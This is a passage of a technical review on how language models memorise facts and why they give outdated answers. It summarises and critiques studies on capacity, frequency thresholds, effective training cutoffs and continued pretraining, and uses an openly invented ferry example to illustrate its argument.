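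When one kind of fact appeared more often, the models memorised more of it and less of the other kind. The order of training had an even larger effect. A model trained only on companies' longitudes got 20.9% of them right, but after further training on books' authors, it got none right. It also learned only 13.1% of the authors, compared with 76.1% for a model trained on authors alone. Ordinary pretraining mixes different kinds of facts, so these effects should be less extreme there.

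### Competition with other text

Facts make up a small part of an ordinary corpus, and the rest of the text can reduce how much a model stores about them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by filling seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million people, who each appeared less than once on average. After 100 exposures to each person in the remaining eighth, models stored about 20 times less about those people than they did without the extra text. After 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. When the extra text instead repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, it did not reduce storage. Putting a special token in front of every biography in the remaining eighth cut the 20-fold reduction to twofold, which suggests that models can learn which sources are worth storing.

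Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with real web pages. The table shows how many details a 70-million-parameter model could recall about 320,000 people after training on 32 billion tokens.

| Biographies' share of the training text | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details recalled | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

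More training hardly helped at the lowest share, 20%. After 512 billion tokens, the model had processed each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. It had enough capacity to store them all. If each biography holds about 48 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, together they take about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what the model could store at 2 bits per parameter.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a choice of how to use limited capacity. If a fact makes up a share f of the predictions in training, storing one bit of it lowers the average loss by f bits. The model could spend that bit of capacity on web text instead. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + AM<sup>−α</sup>, where C, A and α are constants. One more bit of capacity then lowers it by αAM<sup>−α−1</sup>. The fact is worth storing only if

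$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\,1+\alpha}}$$

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from learning further patterns and has capacity left to store rarer facts.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies very uneven frequencies and looked for the lowest frequency at which models of different sizes reached 80% accuracy. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. In three families of released models, the popularity a subject needed also tended to fall with model size, but by different amounts in each family. That test measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of counts in the training corpus.

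The threshold applies to a fact's share of the corpus, so adding copies helps only if the corpus does not grow in proportion. Leaving facts out can also help. When Gu and colleagues discarded nearly half of the biographies but kept the biographies' total share of the corpus the same, a 410-million-parameter model went from recalling almost none of the details in the full set to about 40% of them. When they discarded slightly fewer, the model again recalled almost nothing.

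Varying the peak learning rate, the learning rate schedule and the batch size for the 70-million-parameter model did not change the trend. These checks covered only one model size and three shares, but they suggest that a poorly chosen learning rate did not cause the threshold.

Chang and colleagues also proposed a minimum frequency, based on how fast a model forgets between exposures. Gu and colleagues' formula leaves out forgetting because it describes how a fully trained model would best use its capacity. Both limits may apply in real training. The formula may also explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's models eventually overcame the extra biographies. Random details about people who rarely appear offer little to learn, whereas web text always contains more patterns.

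### Faster memorisation through practice

Larger models need fewer passes to memorise natural text, which could be because they are better at language. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, ruled out this explanation by training models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. The kth most common sequence appeared with a probability proportional to 1/k, so the most common one appeared 1,000 times as often as the 1,000th.

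The experiments used models with 12 layers, trained for 200,000 steps, and simpler models with one layer, trained for 80,000. A sequence counted as memorised when the model, given the true bits so far, correctly predicted 90% of the next bits on average. This threshold is strict because even a model with perfect memory would get only about 91 or 92% right for a sequence at rank 10,000. The model needs around 17 bits to tell that sequence from all the others, and it can only guess the bits before that point.

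The number of memorised sequences grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The 12-layer models memorised about one sequence per 100 parameters (1 bit per parameter), and the one-layer models about one per 200 (0.5 bits per parameter). These figures are lower than those of Morris and colleagues, perhaps partly because rare sequences got so little training. In the 12-layer runs, the 10,000th most common sequence appeared only about 420 times, and the loss was still falling slowly when training ended.

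Larger models also memorised the sequences sooner. This can't be because they understood the data better, since random bits have nothing to understand.

Rarer sequences needed fewer exposures. The number n<sub>k</sub> that a model needed to memorise the sequence at rank k followed

$$n_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$$

with α about 0.7 for the 12-layer models and 0.85 for the one-layer models. In a 12-layer model, a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many exposures. Rarity itself was no advantage, because exposures to that sequence were also ten times further apart, so the model took about twice as many steps to memorise it. By then the model had become better at memorising. Common sequences used up many of their exposures early in training, when the model could store little from each.

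Nguyen and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how fast the improvement was. If the model stores r(t) bits per exposure at step t, it has memorised a sequence with probability p<sub>k</sub> when

$$p_k\sum_{s\le t} r(s) \approx 100$$

If r(t) grows as t<sup>β</sup>, the observed pattern requires β = α/(1 − α), which is 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. Doubling the training time would then make each exposure about 5 times as effective in the 12-layer models and about 50 times as effective in the one-layer models. These figures are rough because small changes in α change β a lot when α is close to 1. The improvement eventually stopped, and it stopped later in larger models.

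In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of practice directly by replacing every sequence with a new random one after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The new sequences needed fewer exposures to be memorised than old ones shown at the same frequency. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single exposure.

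The model had forgotten the original sequences by the end of this second period. Nguyen and colleagues then restored the old values of the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, but kept the new attention layers. The combined model could again predict the original sequences better than chance. They conclude that the feedforward layers store particular sequences, while the attention layers learn a reusable way to identify a sequence from its opening bits. Zucchet and colleagues' models also had to develop suitable attention patterns before they could recall facts about invented people.

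All the models in the main comparison used a learning rate of 0.001. The largest ones failed to converge at that rate, and Nguyen and colleagues left them out of their plot of loss against size. The linear rise in capacity therefore comes from models that converged at this rate, and it doesn't show how much the largest models would store at a lower rate. Nguyen and colleagues list the learning rate among the choices that could change their estimates.

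Practice may also stop helping early in a language model's training, since Chang and colleagues found that OLMo's gain per exposure did not grow at later checkpoints. Single exposures also had little effect on a Pythia model with over 100 times as many parameters as the one-layer model that memorised some sequences after one exposure.

### Reports of memory collapse

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, report that repeating a fact more often in training data can make it harder for a model to recall. They took 58 billion tokens of web text, removed text that contained any of 28,108 facts from Wikidata, and then inserted each fact between 10 and 10,000 times. A typical inserted sentence had the form "The color of X is Y". They trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters and tested recall by checking which of four answers to a question the model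 assigned the highest probability.

Accuracy rose with the number of copies of the inserted facts up to a point and then fell, eventually below that of models trained without them. Lv and colleagues call this decline memory collapse. Larger models were more accurate at any given number of copies, but their accuracy peaked with fewer. In corpora of 75 and 100 billion tokens, accuracy peaked at a higher number of copies, which fits the other evidence that a text's share of the corpus matters.

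Lack of space can't explain the collapse. Even at 50 bits each, the facts would take up only 1.4 million bits, about 1% of what the smallest model could store at 1 bit per parameter. More likely, the models learned the inserted sentences too rigidly to answer questions about them, as Model A did with the ferry notice. Lv and colleagues found that varied wording made little difference except in very small models, but they tested only 100 copies of each fact. Whether varied wording would prevent a collapse at 10,000 copies is unknown. If an inserted sentence has about ten tokens, 10,000 copies of every fact would also make up about 5% of the corpus, all in six sentence patterns.

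The learning rate is another possible cause of the size effect. It peaked at 0.0003 for every model, which may not have suited all sizes equally well. Lv and colleagues also offer a formula in which the best number of copies falls as total computation rises. But a larger corpus also requires more computation, and it raised the best number of copies, so a single curve of this kind cannot describe the effects of both model size and corpus size.

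### How larger models keep rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied the other end of the frequency range. They began with a simple network that had to learn 32 tasks of unequal frequency. Each task depends on several features, and the network has room for a limited number of them. They proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest values of

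$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

where π<sub>k</sub> is the frequency of task k and λ<sub>k,j</sub> is how much feature j helps with that task. If a minor feature accounts for 4% of a task that makes up half the data, its value is 0.02. The main feature of a rare task might account for 90% of it, but if the task makes up 1% of the data, the value is only 0.009. A small network uses its space on the first feature and never learns the second, however long it trains.

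This resembles Gu and colleagues' account, but Huang and colleagues also studied what happens between exposures. They withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps between exposures, then gave the network enough examples at once to keep the overall frequency the same. Small networks improved at each exposure, but training on the common tasks undid the gain before the next one. Large networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks caused only small updates and the gains on the rare task accumulated.

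Researchers inserted two artificial tasks into the pretraining of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. When examples of the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. The models learned the comparison task less well when its examples arrived in groups 100 batches apart than when the same number of examples was spread evenly across all batches.

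For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues also measured how closely the updates from ordinary text matched the direction that would improve performance on the task. The average similarity was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with wide variation between batches. It was close to zero in the one-billion-parameter model, so ordinary text hardly affected performance on the task. This is direct evidence that the larger model had less interference during training, whereas the signal-and-interference account of Smith and colleagues concerns how finished models retrieve facts.

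Both tasks follow rules that also apply to unseen examples, so the experiment did not measure memorisation of separate facts, but it does show how model size can slow forgetting. It does not contradict the reports of memory collapse, because Lv and colleagues' larger models did better than smaller ones at every count where both were tested, including the lowest.

### From artificial data to natural text

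The capacity estimates set an upper limit on how much real models can memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 could store about 25 billion bits, or only 0.004 bits for each of the 5.93 trillion tokens in its corpus. If ordinary prose contains about 4 bits per token that the model could not predict, which corresponds to a perplexity of 16, the model could store at most 126 million different 50-token passages. That is about 0.1% of the corpus, even if all the model's parameters were used only to store them.

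A much larger part of a corpus can still be extractable, because a model needs to store a passage only once even if the corpus contains 1,000 copies of it. Text that is easy to predict also takes less space to store. The limit is therefore consistent with the finding that recited text is largely licences, scripture and other widely copied material.

A large model has ample capacity to store any one text. By the same estimate, a novel of 100,000 tokens contains about 400,000 bits, which would fill 200,000 parameters at 2 bits each, or 0.0003% of a 70-billion-parameter model. If such a model can't recite a little-known novel, that is probably because the novel appeared too few times in the training data and competed with other text.

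Sharp thresholds should be harder to see in natural text. Gu and colleagues point out that a source such as Wikipedia mixes simple facts with complex explanations, which may have different thresholds. Accuracy on the whole source could therefore rise smoothly even if the model learns each fact quite suddenly. The number of bits a real fact takes up also depends on how people write about it, since models may store a fact and its reverse separately.

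## Testing whether models keep outdated facts

A model can give outdated answers even when it has spare capacity, because a corpus gathered over many years contains both old statements and the newer ones that replaced them. Some answers are outdated because the fact changed after the training cutoff, the date at which developers stopped collecting text. Others are harder to explain, because the corpus contained the new fact and the model still gives the old one. To study these cases, researchers need questions whose answers changed at a known date.

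### Medical verdicts that changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) took its questions from reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the studies on a medical question and updates many of its conclusions as evidence grows. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk.

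The researchers had a language model turn the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to 2024 into 16,501 questions, each with one of three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information). Two annotators checked a sample of 100 and found 92% of the verdicts correct. For 1,535 questions, the review had more than one published version, and for 512 of these the verdict had changed. The annotators checked all 512 by hand. Eight models then chose a verdict for each question without consulting any documents.

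Vladika and colleagues scored the answers to the 512 questions against the old verdicts and against the new ones. For each verdict, precision P is the share of the model's answers with that verdict that are right, and recall R is the share of questions with that verdict that the model gets right. The two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the table gives the average over the three verdicts, as a percentage. The last column is the share of answers that match the old verdict.

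| Model | F1, old verdicts | F1, new verdicts | Difference | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
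| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |

The differences here come from subtracting one column from the other. The paper prints +2.9 for OLMo 2 and −1.5 for BioMistral. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts, but Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge.

### Comparison with guessing

A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would match the old verdict 33% of the time, and its F1 score would be about 33 against either set of verdicts. The tested models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time, and all their F1 scores are within 7 points of 33. With 512 questions, chance alone could move the share of outdated answers about 4 points either way. Only GPT-4o, Mistral and DeepSeek V3 differ from 33% by more than that.

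Even those three might have got their results without knowing any medicine. "Not enough information" was the old verdict for 237 of the 512 questions but the new verdict for only 160, so a model that often gives that answer looks outdated. A model that ignored the questions and answered "not enough information" 60% of the time, "supported" 30% and "refuted" 10% would match 39% of the old verdicts and 34% of the new ones, which is close to GPT-4o's result. If Llama 3.3 often answers "supported", that might be why it looks up to date.

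Average recall avoids this problem. If a model gives the three verdicts with probabilities q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub> and q<sub>3</sub> whatever the question, its recall for each verdict equals that probability, so the average is

$$\frac{q_1+q_2+q_3}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

whichever verdict it prefers. The eight models' average recall was between 35.3% and 39.8% against the old verdicts, with a mean of 37.6%. Against the new verdicts it ranged from 30.8% to 39.3%, with a mean of 35.1%. The models therefore do seem to know something about the old verdicts, and slightly more than about the new ones, but the gap of 2.5 points is small.

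The models' written explanations give some further support. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. On the full set of questions, the average F1 of five models was also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. They put every model's cutoff in 2023, so a cutoff can explain only the end of this decline. The later questions may also have been harder.

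*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) also reports a gradual decline on recent medical guidance, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. But the models' accuracy on superseded guidance was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance, which is evidence against the idea that models simply know old medicine better. The two results may be compatible, because a model can repeat an old recommendation without knowing when it applied. The models' answers in that study often changed erratically from one year to the next.

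### Untested explanations

Vladika and colleagues suggest that models give outdated answers partly because older reviews appear more often in training data. They searched Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens that they describe as OLMo 2's training data, for the title of every review in their dataset. The mean and median number of matches fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest, probably because older reviews have had more time to spread across the web.

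A title count is only a rough guide to how often a verdict appears, because Cochrane updates often keep the title of the version they replace, and a page that cites an old review may do so to correct it. The results for OLMo 2, the only model whose corpus was searched, also don't fit the explanation well, since it is one of the two models that scored higher against the new verdicts.

The researchers also cite learning rate and model size as possible causes, based on experiments by Tirumala and colleagues and Biderman and colleagues. They did not vary learning rate, model size or how often a text appears in training data separately. Their eight models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and came from different developers, who used different data and training settings. The results show no clear pattern by size. The two models that did better on new verdicts have 13 billion and 70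 billion parameters, and the largest model did better on old ones.

A learning rate or model size applies to both the old statement and the new one, so if a model keeps the old one, the reason must be a difference between them, such as their frequency, wording or place in training. In injection experiments, models retained late text best, but this favours the newer statement only if it also comes later in training, and developers usually mix text from different years.

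### Answers that were once right

An outdated answer to a multiple-choice question is hard to tell from a guess. The difference is clearer when a question has many possible answers, such as who holds an office, because a model is unlikely to name a former holder by chance.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, each worded in three ways. The researchers graded every answer by hand and counted it as current if it was right in 2023, the year of the models' cutoff. Base models, which have had only pretraining, gave the current answer to 4% of prompts, a real but older answer to 81%, and an invented answer to 15%. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the models refused to answer 54%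 of prompts, and the answers they did give were closer to the cutoff.

The prompts partly explain the 81%. A base model had to continue sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". People have truthfully written that sentence about many cities, and the prompt doesn't indicate when it was written, so a base model that predicts its training text well should often name an older city. The result shows that old answers dominate when a prompt gives no date, but not that the model lacks the current answer.

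In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) separated outdated answers from invented ones. They asked six instruction-tuned models 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and company owners in particular years from 2010 to 2026. They then compared each answer with a dated list of everyone who had held the position.

The table covers wrong answers about positions whose holder changed after the model's cutoff. In stale recall, the model names someone who had left before the cutoff, so its training data could have mentioned a successor. If it names the person in office at the cutoff, the answer is as recent as its training data allowed.

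| Model | Cutoff | Stale recall | Holder at the cutoff | No match in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 190 | 165 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 58 | 46 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 76 | 81 | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 18 | 19 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 71 | 56 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 41 | 29 | 187 |

Every model gave far more unmatched answers than stale ones. Some may be real people missing from the list or known by another name, but most are probably made up. A benchmark that counts every wrong answer about a changed fact as outdated would therefore greatly overstate how often models keep old facts. Models still gave stale answers about as often as they named the holder at the cutoff.

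A model's confidence doesn't reliably show which of its answers are outdated. In 31% of cases where a model recalled an outdated fact, it was more confident in that answer than in a typical correct one. However, when given one outdated answer and one invented answer, a simple classifier using the model's internal states could tell them apart 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

### When a model has learned both facts

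A model may give an old answer even though it has also learned the new one. To look for such conflicts, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, 2026) collected 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one person directly succeeded another in a role such as head of state, chief executive or head coach. They tested four base models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two names after an undated question ("Who is the head coach of ...?") and a dated one ("As of 2023, who was ...?").

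When the question gave no date, the old name was more probable than the new one in 53% to 54% of cases in all four models. A model with no information about either person would favour the old name about half the time, so this is only a slight preference overall. Hossain and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the new name had an average probability of at least 5% per token when the question included a date. Of these, 4% to 10% were conflicts, in which the old name was more probable without a date and the new name was more probable with one.

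A short prefix giving the date made the models favour the new name over the old one in 61% to 81% of the conflict cases. Hossain and colleagues had selected those cases because another dated prompt had this effect, so the figure mainly shows that the effect usually persists when the wording changes. Asking for the most up-to-date answer without giving a date worked in only 15% to 42% of cases.

The experiment establishes that a model can prefer an old answer even when it has learned the new one. How often this happens is less clear. Each model preferred the old name in more than 4,600 cases, but only 101 of these (about 2%) in the smallest model and 596 (about 13%) in Llama 3.1 8B met the definition of a conflict. In the remaining cases, the model may never have learned the new name, or may have learned it too weakly to pass the test.

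The conflicts seem to depend on the training data. Two Qwen models trained on the same data shared 38 conflict cases, about 13 times as many as expected by chance given the number in each model. Mistral and Llama shared 193, about 6 times as many as expected. Hossain and colleagues compare only the raw counts and infer that the recency of the training data matters more than model family, but the Qwen models agree more relative to chance. Part of the agreement in both pairs may arise because models recall the same well-known people.

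Hossain and colleagues suggest that models keep outdated facts because those facts appeared more often in training than the newer ones. They tested this only indirectly, by comparing different models, and did not count how often each name appears in the training data.

### Why a corpus contains so much old text

A model's stated cutoff is the date of its newest training text, not its typical training text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model fits best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff.

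For RedPajama, an openly documented 7-billion-parameter model, that month was in mid-2019, although its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages collected repeatedly from across the web. A crawl from 2023 still picks up copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years earlier.

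Deduplication often misses these copies because they differ in small ways, such as spacing or citation numbers. Another corpus, RefinedWeb, excludes every page from Wikipedia's own site, but Cheng and colleagues still found many Wikipedia articles in it that came from other sites. By contrast, the full copy of the newest version usually enters a corpus only once.

A comparison of two Pythia versions comes close to testing the effect of frequency. The Pile contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and Pythia models trained on it have a sharp minimum in perplexity on text from that month. The versions trained on the deduplicated Pile have no sharp minimum, and their effective cutoff is earlier, so removing extra copies of the newer text moved the models towards older text. However, deduplication also changed the rest of the corpus, and perplexity on whole articles is not the same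 as accuracy on questions.

Later models show an even larger gap. Using the same method, van Adrichem and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B best fits Wikipedia from May 2019, although its cutoff is December 2023. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which has the same cutoff, best fits Wikipedia from September 2018. They also tried finding the year at which a model switches from past to present or future tense after the words "In [year] there". Across 13 base models, that year differed from the cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method.

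Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore consider tense the better way to estimate a cutoff. But the two methods measure different things, since a model can have seen enough recent text to get its tenses right and still fit an old version of an encyclopedia article best. Stated cutoffs can also mislead. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that when a model is available only through its developer's service, even its release date does not reliably limit how recent its knowledge may be.

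### How an old answer can outnumber a new one

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the Skerrow ferry left from Pier 4 from 2010 to 2021 and has left from Pier 9 since the start of 2022. Each year, ten new web pages mention the pier in use at the time. A training corpus that ends in December 2023 then contains 120 pages with the old pier and 20 with the new one.

If all the pages use the same wording up to the number, a model lowers its loss most by matching the shares in the corpus. Let s be the share of statements that name Pier 9 and p the probability that the model gives to Pier 9. If only these two piers appear, the average loss on the number is

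$$L(p) = -s\ln p-(1-s)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when p = s. With 20 new statements out of 140, the best probability for Pier 9 is 14%. Greedy decoding always picks Pier 4.

Repeated crawls make this worse. Suppose the corpus combines five crawls, one at the end of each year from 2019 to 2023, every page stays online, and deduplication removes none of the copies. A page from 2015 then appears five times and a page from 2023 only once. The corpus contains 570 page copies for the old pier and 30 for the new one.

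A date can reverse the result. Suppose 12 statements in the corpus begin with "In 2023", and ten of them name Pier 9 while the other two come from outdated sites.

| Text that the model learns from | Pier 4 | Pier 9 | Best probability for Pier 9 | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each page | 120 | 20 | 14% | Pier 4 |
| All copies from five crawls | 570 | 30 | 5% | Pier 4 |
| Statements that open with "In 2023" | 2 | 10 | 83% | Pier 9 |

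The same model can therefore give the old answer to an undated question and the new one to a dated question, as in the conflict cases of Hossain and colleagues. It still has the new fact, and its undated answer is a good prediction of its training text. If nothing else changed, the new pier would need to stay in use for as long as the old one did before the two were equally common in the training text, even if the text had only one copy of each page.

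Real models won't match these shares exactly. Gu and colleagues found that a fact can be too rare for a model to store, so a small model may learn nothing from 20 scattered statements. In that case, adding a date wouldn't help. People may also write far more about a change than about a long-standing arrangement, so the new fact would catch up sooner.

### Larger and newer models

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models in June 2026 on medical recommendations that had been reversed. It compared 33 reversals that predate the models by years with 87 that happened shortly before or after training. The table shows the share of questions that models answered in line with the new recommendation when they had no documents to consult.

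| Model | Older reversals | Recent reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 74% |
| MedGemma 4B | 88% | 68% |
| MedGemma 27B | 100% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 89% |

The April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. So leading models gave correct answers about most of these changes, and every model did so for nearly all the older ones. This is consistent with new statements accumulating, but the questions about recent changes differ from those about older changes and may be harder. The newest models also have an advantage unrelated to memorisation, because their training data probably include more text written after each change.

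Within each of the three families, the larger model was 8 to 10 points more accurate on recent reversals. With only 87 questions, each of these differences could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. This pattern is consistent with larger models being able to learn a new fact from fewer exposures.

Other measures give more mixed results. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the effective cutoff was the same for small and large models in both the Pythia and LLaMA families. Larger models fit all the text better, with no extra improvement on the newer versions. We would expect this from the ferry example, since a larger model that matches the shares in its corpus more closely still prefers Pier 4.

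Elbadry and colleagues tested two Gemma models on positions that had changed hands since the cutoff. The 9-billion-parameter model gave 71 stale answers and the 2-billion-parameter model gave 41, so by that count alone the larger one looks more outdated. But it also gave fewer unmatched answers (135 against 187) and more correct answers about positions that hadn't changed (763 against 352). The larger model has learned more names, old and new, and so has more old names to give. Hossain and colleagues' results for Qwen are consistent with this, since conflicts made up 4.1% of the cases kept for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 7-billion-parameter one, while the overall preference for old names was about the same.

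Larger models seem to learn more new facts and give fewer made-up answers, but there is little evidence that size makes a model more likely to give a new fact instead of an old one when it has learned both.

### What would show that frequency is the cause

In finished models, it is hard to separate the effect of how often a text appears in training from the effect of how late it appears. OLMo 2 was pretrained in two stages, first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated collection. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often the words "In [year] there" preceded each tense in samples from both stages. The counts implied that the current year was 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The year at which the models switched tense moved from 2021 or 2022 after the first stage to 2023 or 2024 after the second. The switch thus moved in the same direction as the counts, but because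 the second stage came last, the models had also seen its text most recently.

An injection experiment could separate the two. Researchers would invent several hundred facts, each with an old and a new version, and randomly assign each version 4, 16 or 64 copies. They would need to vary the wording equally across versions and spread the copies evenly through the same stretch of training. They would then ask the model about each fact with and without a date.

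Suppose 16 copies are enough for a model to learn a fact when no other version competes with it. If outdated answers come from competition between old and new versions, a model trained on 64 old copies and 16 new ones should give the old answer to an undated question. A model trained on 4 old copies and 16 new ones should give the new answer. If outdated answers come instead from a failure to learn new facts, the number of old copies should hardly matter. A model would give the new answer whenever it trained on 16 new copies, and would fail to give it after only 4, even if the training data contained no old copies.

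Repeating the experiment with all the new copies in the last quarter of training would measure the effect of timing. Training models of several sizes on the same text, each at more than one learning rate, would show whether size or learning rate changes the ratio of new to old copies at which the model starts giving the new answer.

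## Training on newer text to replace outdated facts

The most direct way to update a finished model is to continue its pretraining on text from after its cutoff. The newer statements then come last in training, at a learning rate the researchers choose. Öncel, Ali and colleagues did this in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) with six models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

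### Newer web pages and questions from the news

The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from Common Crawl. Five of the models trained on crawls from March 2024 to June 2025. Gemma 3 has a later cutoff, so its text started in mid-August 2024. The main version of the corpus kept only the pages rated most educational, about 6 billion tokens.

Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. The rest were for pages that had been crawled before and may not have changed. Training on those pages again helps a model retain facts that are still true, but it may also repeat outdated ones.

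The test questions came from Daily Oracle, which automatically turns each day's news into true-or-false and four-option multiple-choice questions. For a model with a cutoff in December 2023, 25,065 questions covered earlier events and 9,738 covered later ones. Öncel and colleagues scored the responses by F1 averaged over the possible answers, the same measure used for the medical verdicts.

Scores on events after the cutoff rose in five of the six models, and the average gain across all six was 0.043. Scores on earlier events rose by an average of 0.027. These averages use the best learning rate tried for each model, which makes them slightly too favourable. Training two of the models again changed their scores by up to 0.015.

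### Eleven learning rates for one model

Öncel and colleagues varied the learning rate most thoroughly for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They describe nine peak rates, but their tables list eleven, from 0.000001 to 0.0003. The table below shows five of these, with average accuracy on 13 general benchmarks in the last column.

| Peak learning rate | Older events, multiple choice | Newer events, multiple choice | Older events, true or false | Newer events, true or false | General benchmarks |
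|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 0.000001 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.00001 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.0003 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The average of the four news scores is highest, at 0.51, with a learning rate of 0.00003. At 0.0003, the rate that gives the highest benchmark average, the news average is 0.45, slightly below the original model's score. Öncel and colleagues conclude that the best rate for learning facts is about a tenth of the best rate for general ability.

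Raising the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.0001 lowers the average score on older events from 0.50 to about 0.47, while the average score on newer events stays at about 0.52. On multiple-choice questions alone, however, the score on newer events improves over this range and is highest at 0.0001. At 0.0003, the model loses its gains on both older and newer events.

The peak at 0.00003 comes from the true-or-false questions, where F1 exaggerates the improvement. On newer events, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. F1 is low for a model that gives the same answer to most questions, so part of the rise in F1 probably reflects a more even mix of answers.

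The rise in general ability is also doubtful. Three of the 13 benchmarks account for all of it, and the average of the other ten fell by about one point. One of the three, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions. The model's score on it rose from 0.38 to 0.62, as it would if the model switched from always answering "no" to always answering "yes".

The best learning rate also differs between models. At a rate of 0.000001, OLMo 2 1B improved from 0.45 to 0.50 on the news questions, while Gemma hardly changed. At about 0.000026, OLMo's score fell to 0.44. Llama 3.2 1B got worse at every rate tried.

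### Questions gained and lost

An average can hide answers that changed in both directions. Öncel and colleagues therefore counted the questions that each model newly got right and those it newly got wrong. On true-or-false questions about newer events, OLMo 2 7B gained 25.3% and lost 13.1%. Across 191 comparisons of this kind, the two shares were related by

$$\text{lost} \approx 0.60 \times \text{gained} + 2.5\ \text{percentage points}$$

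Both shares grew with the learning rate, and the difference between them was largest at intermediate rates. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that storing a new fact disturbs old ones.

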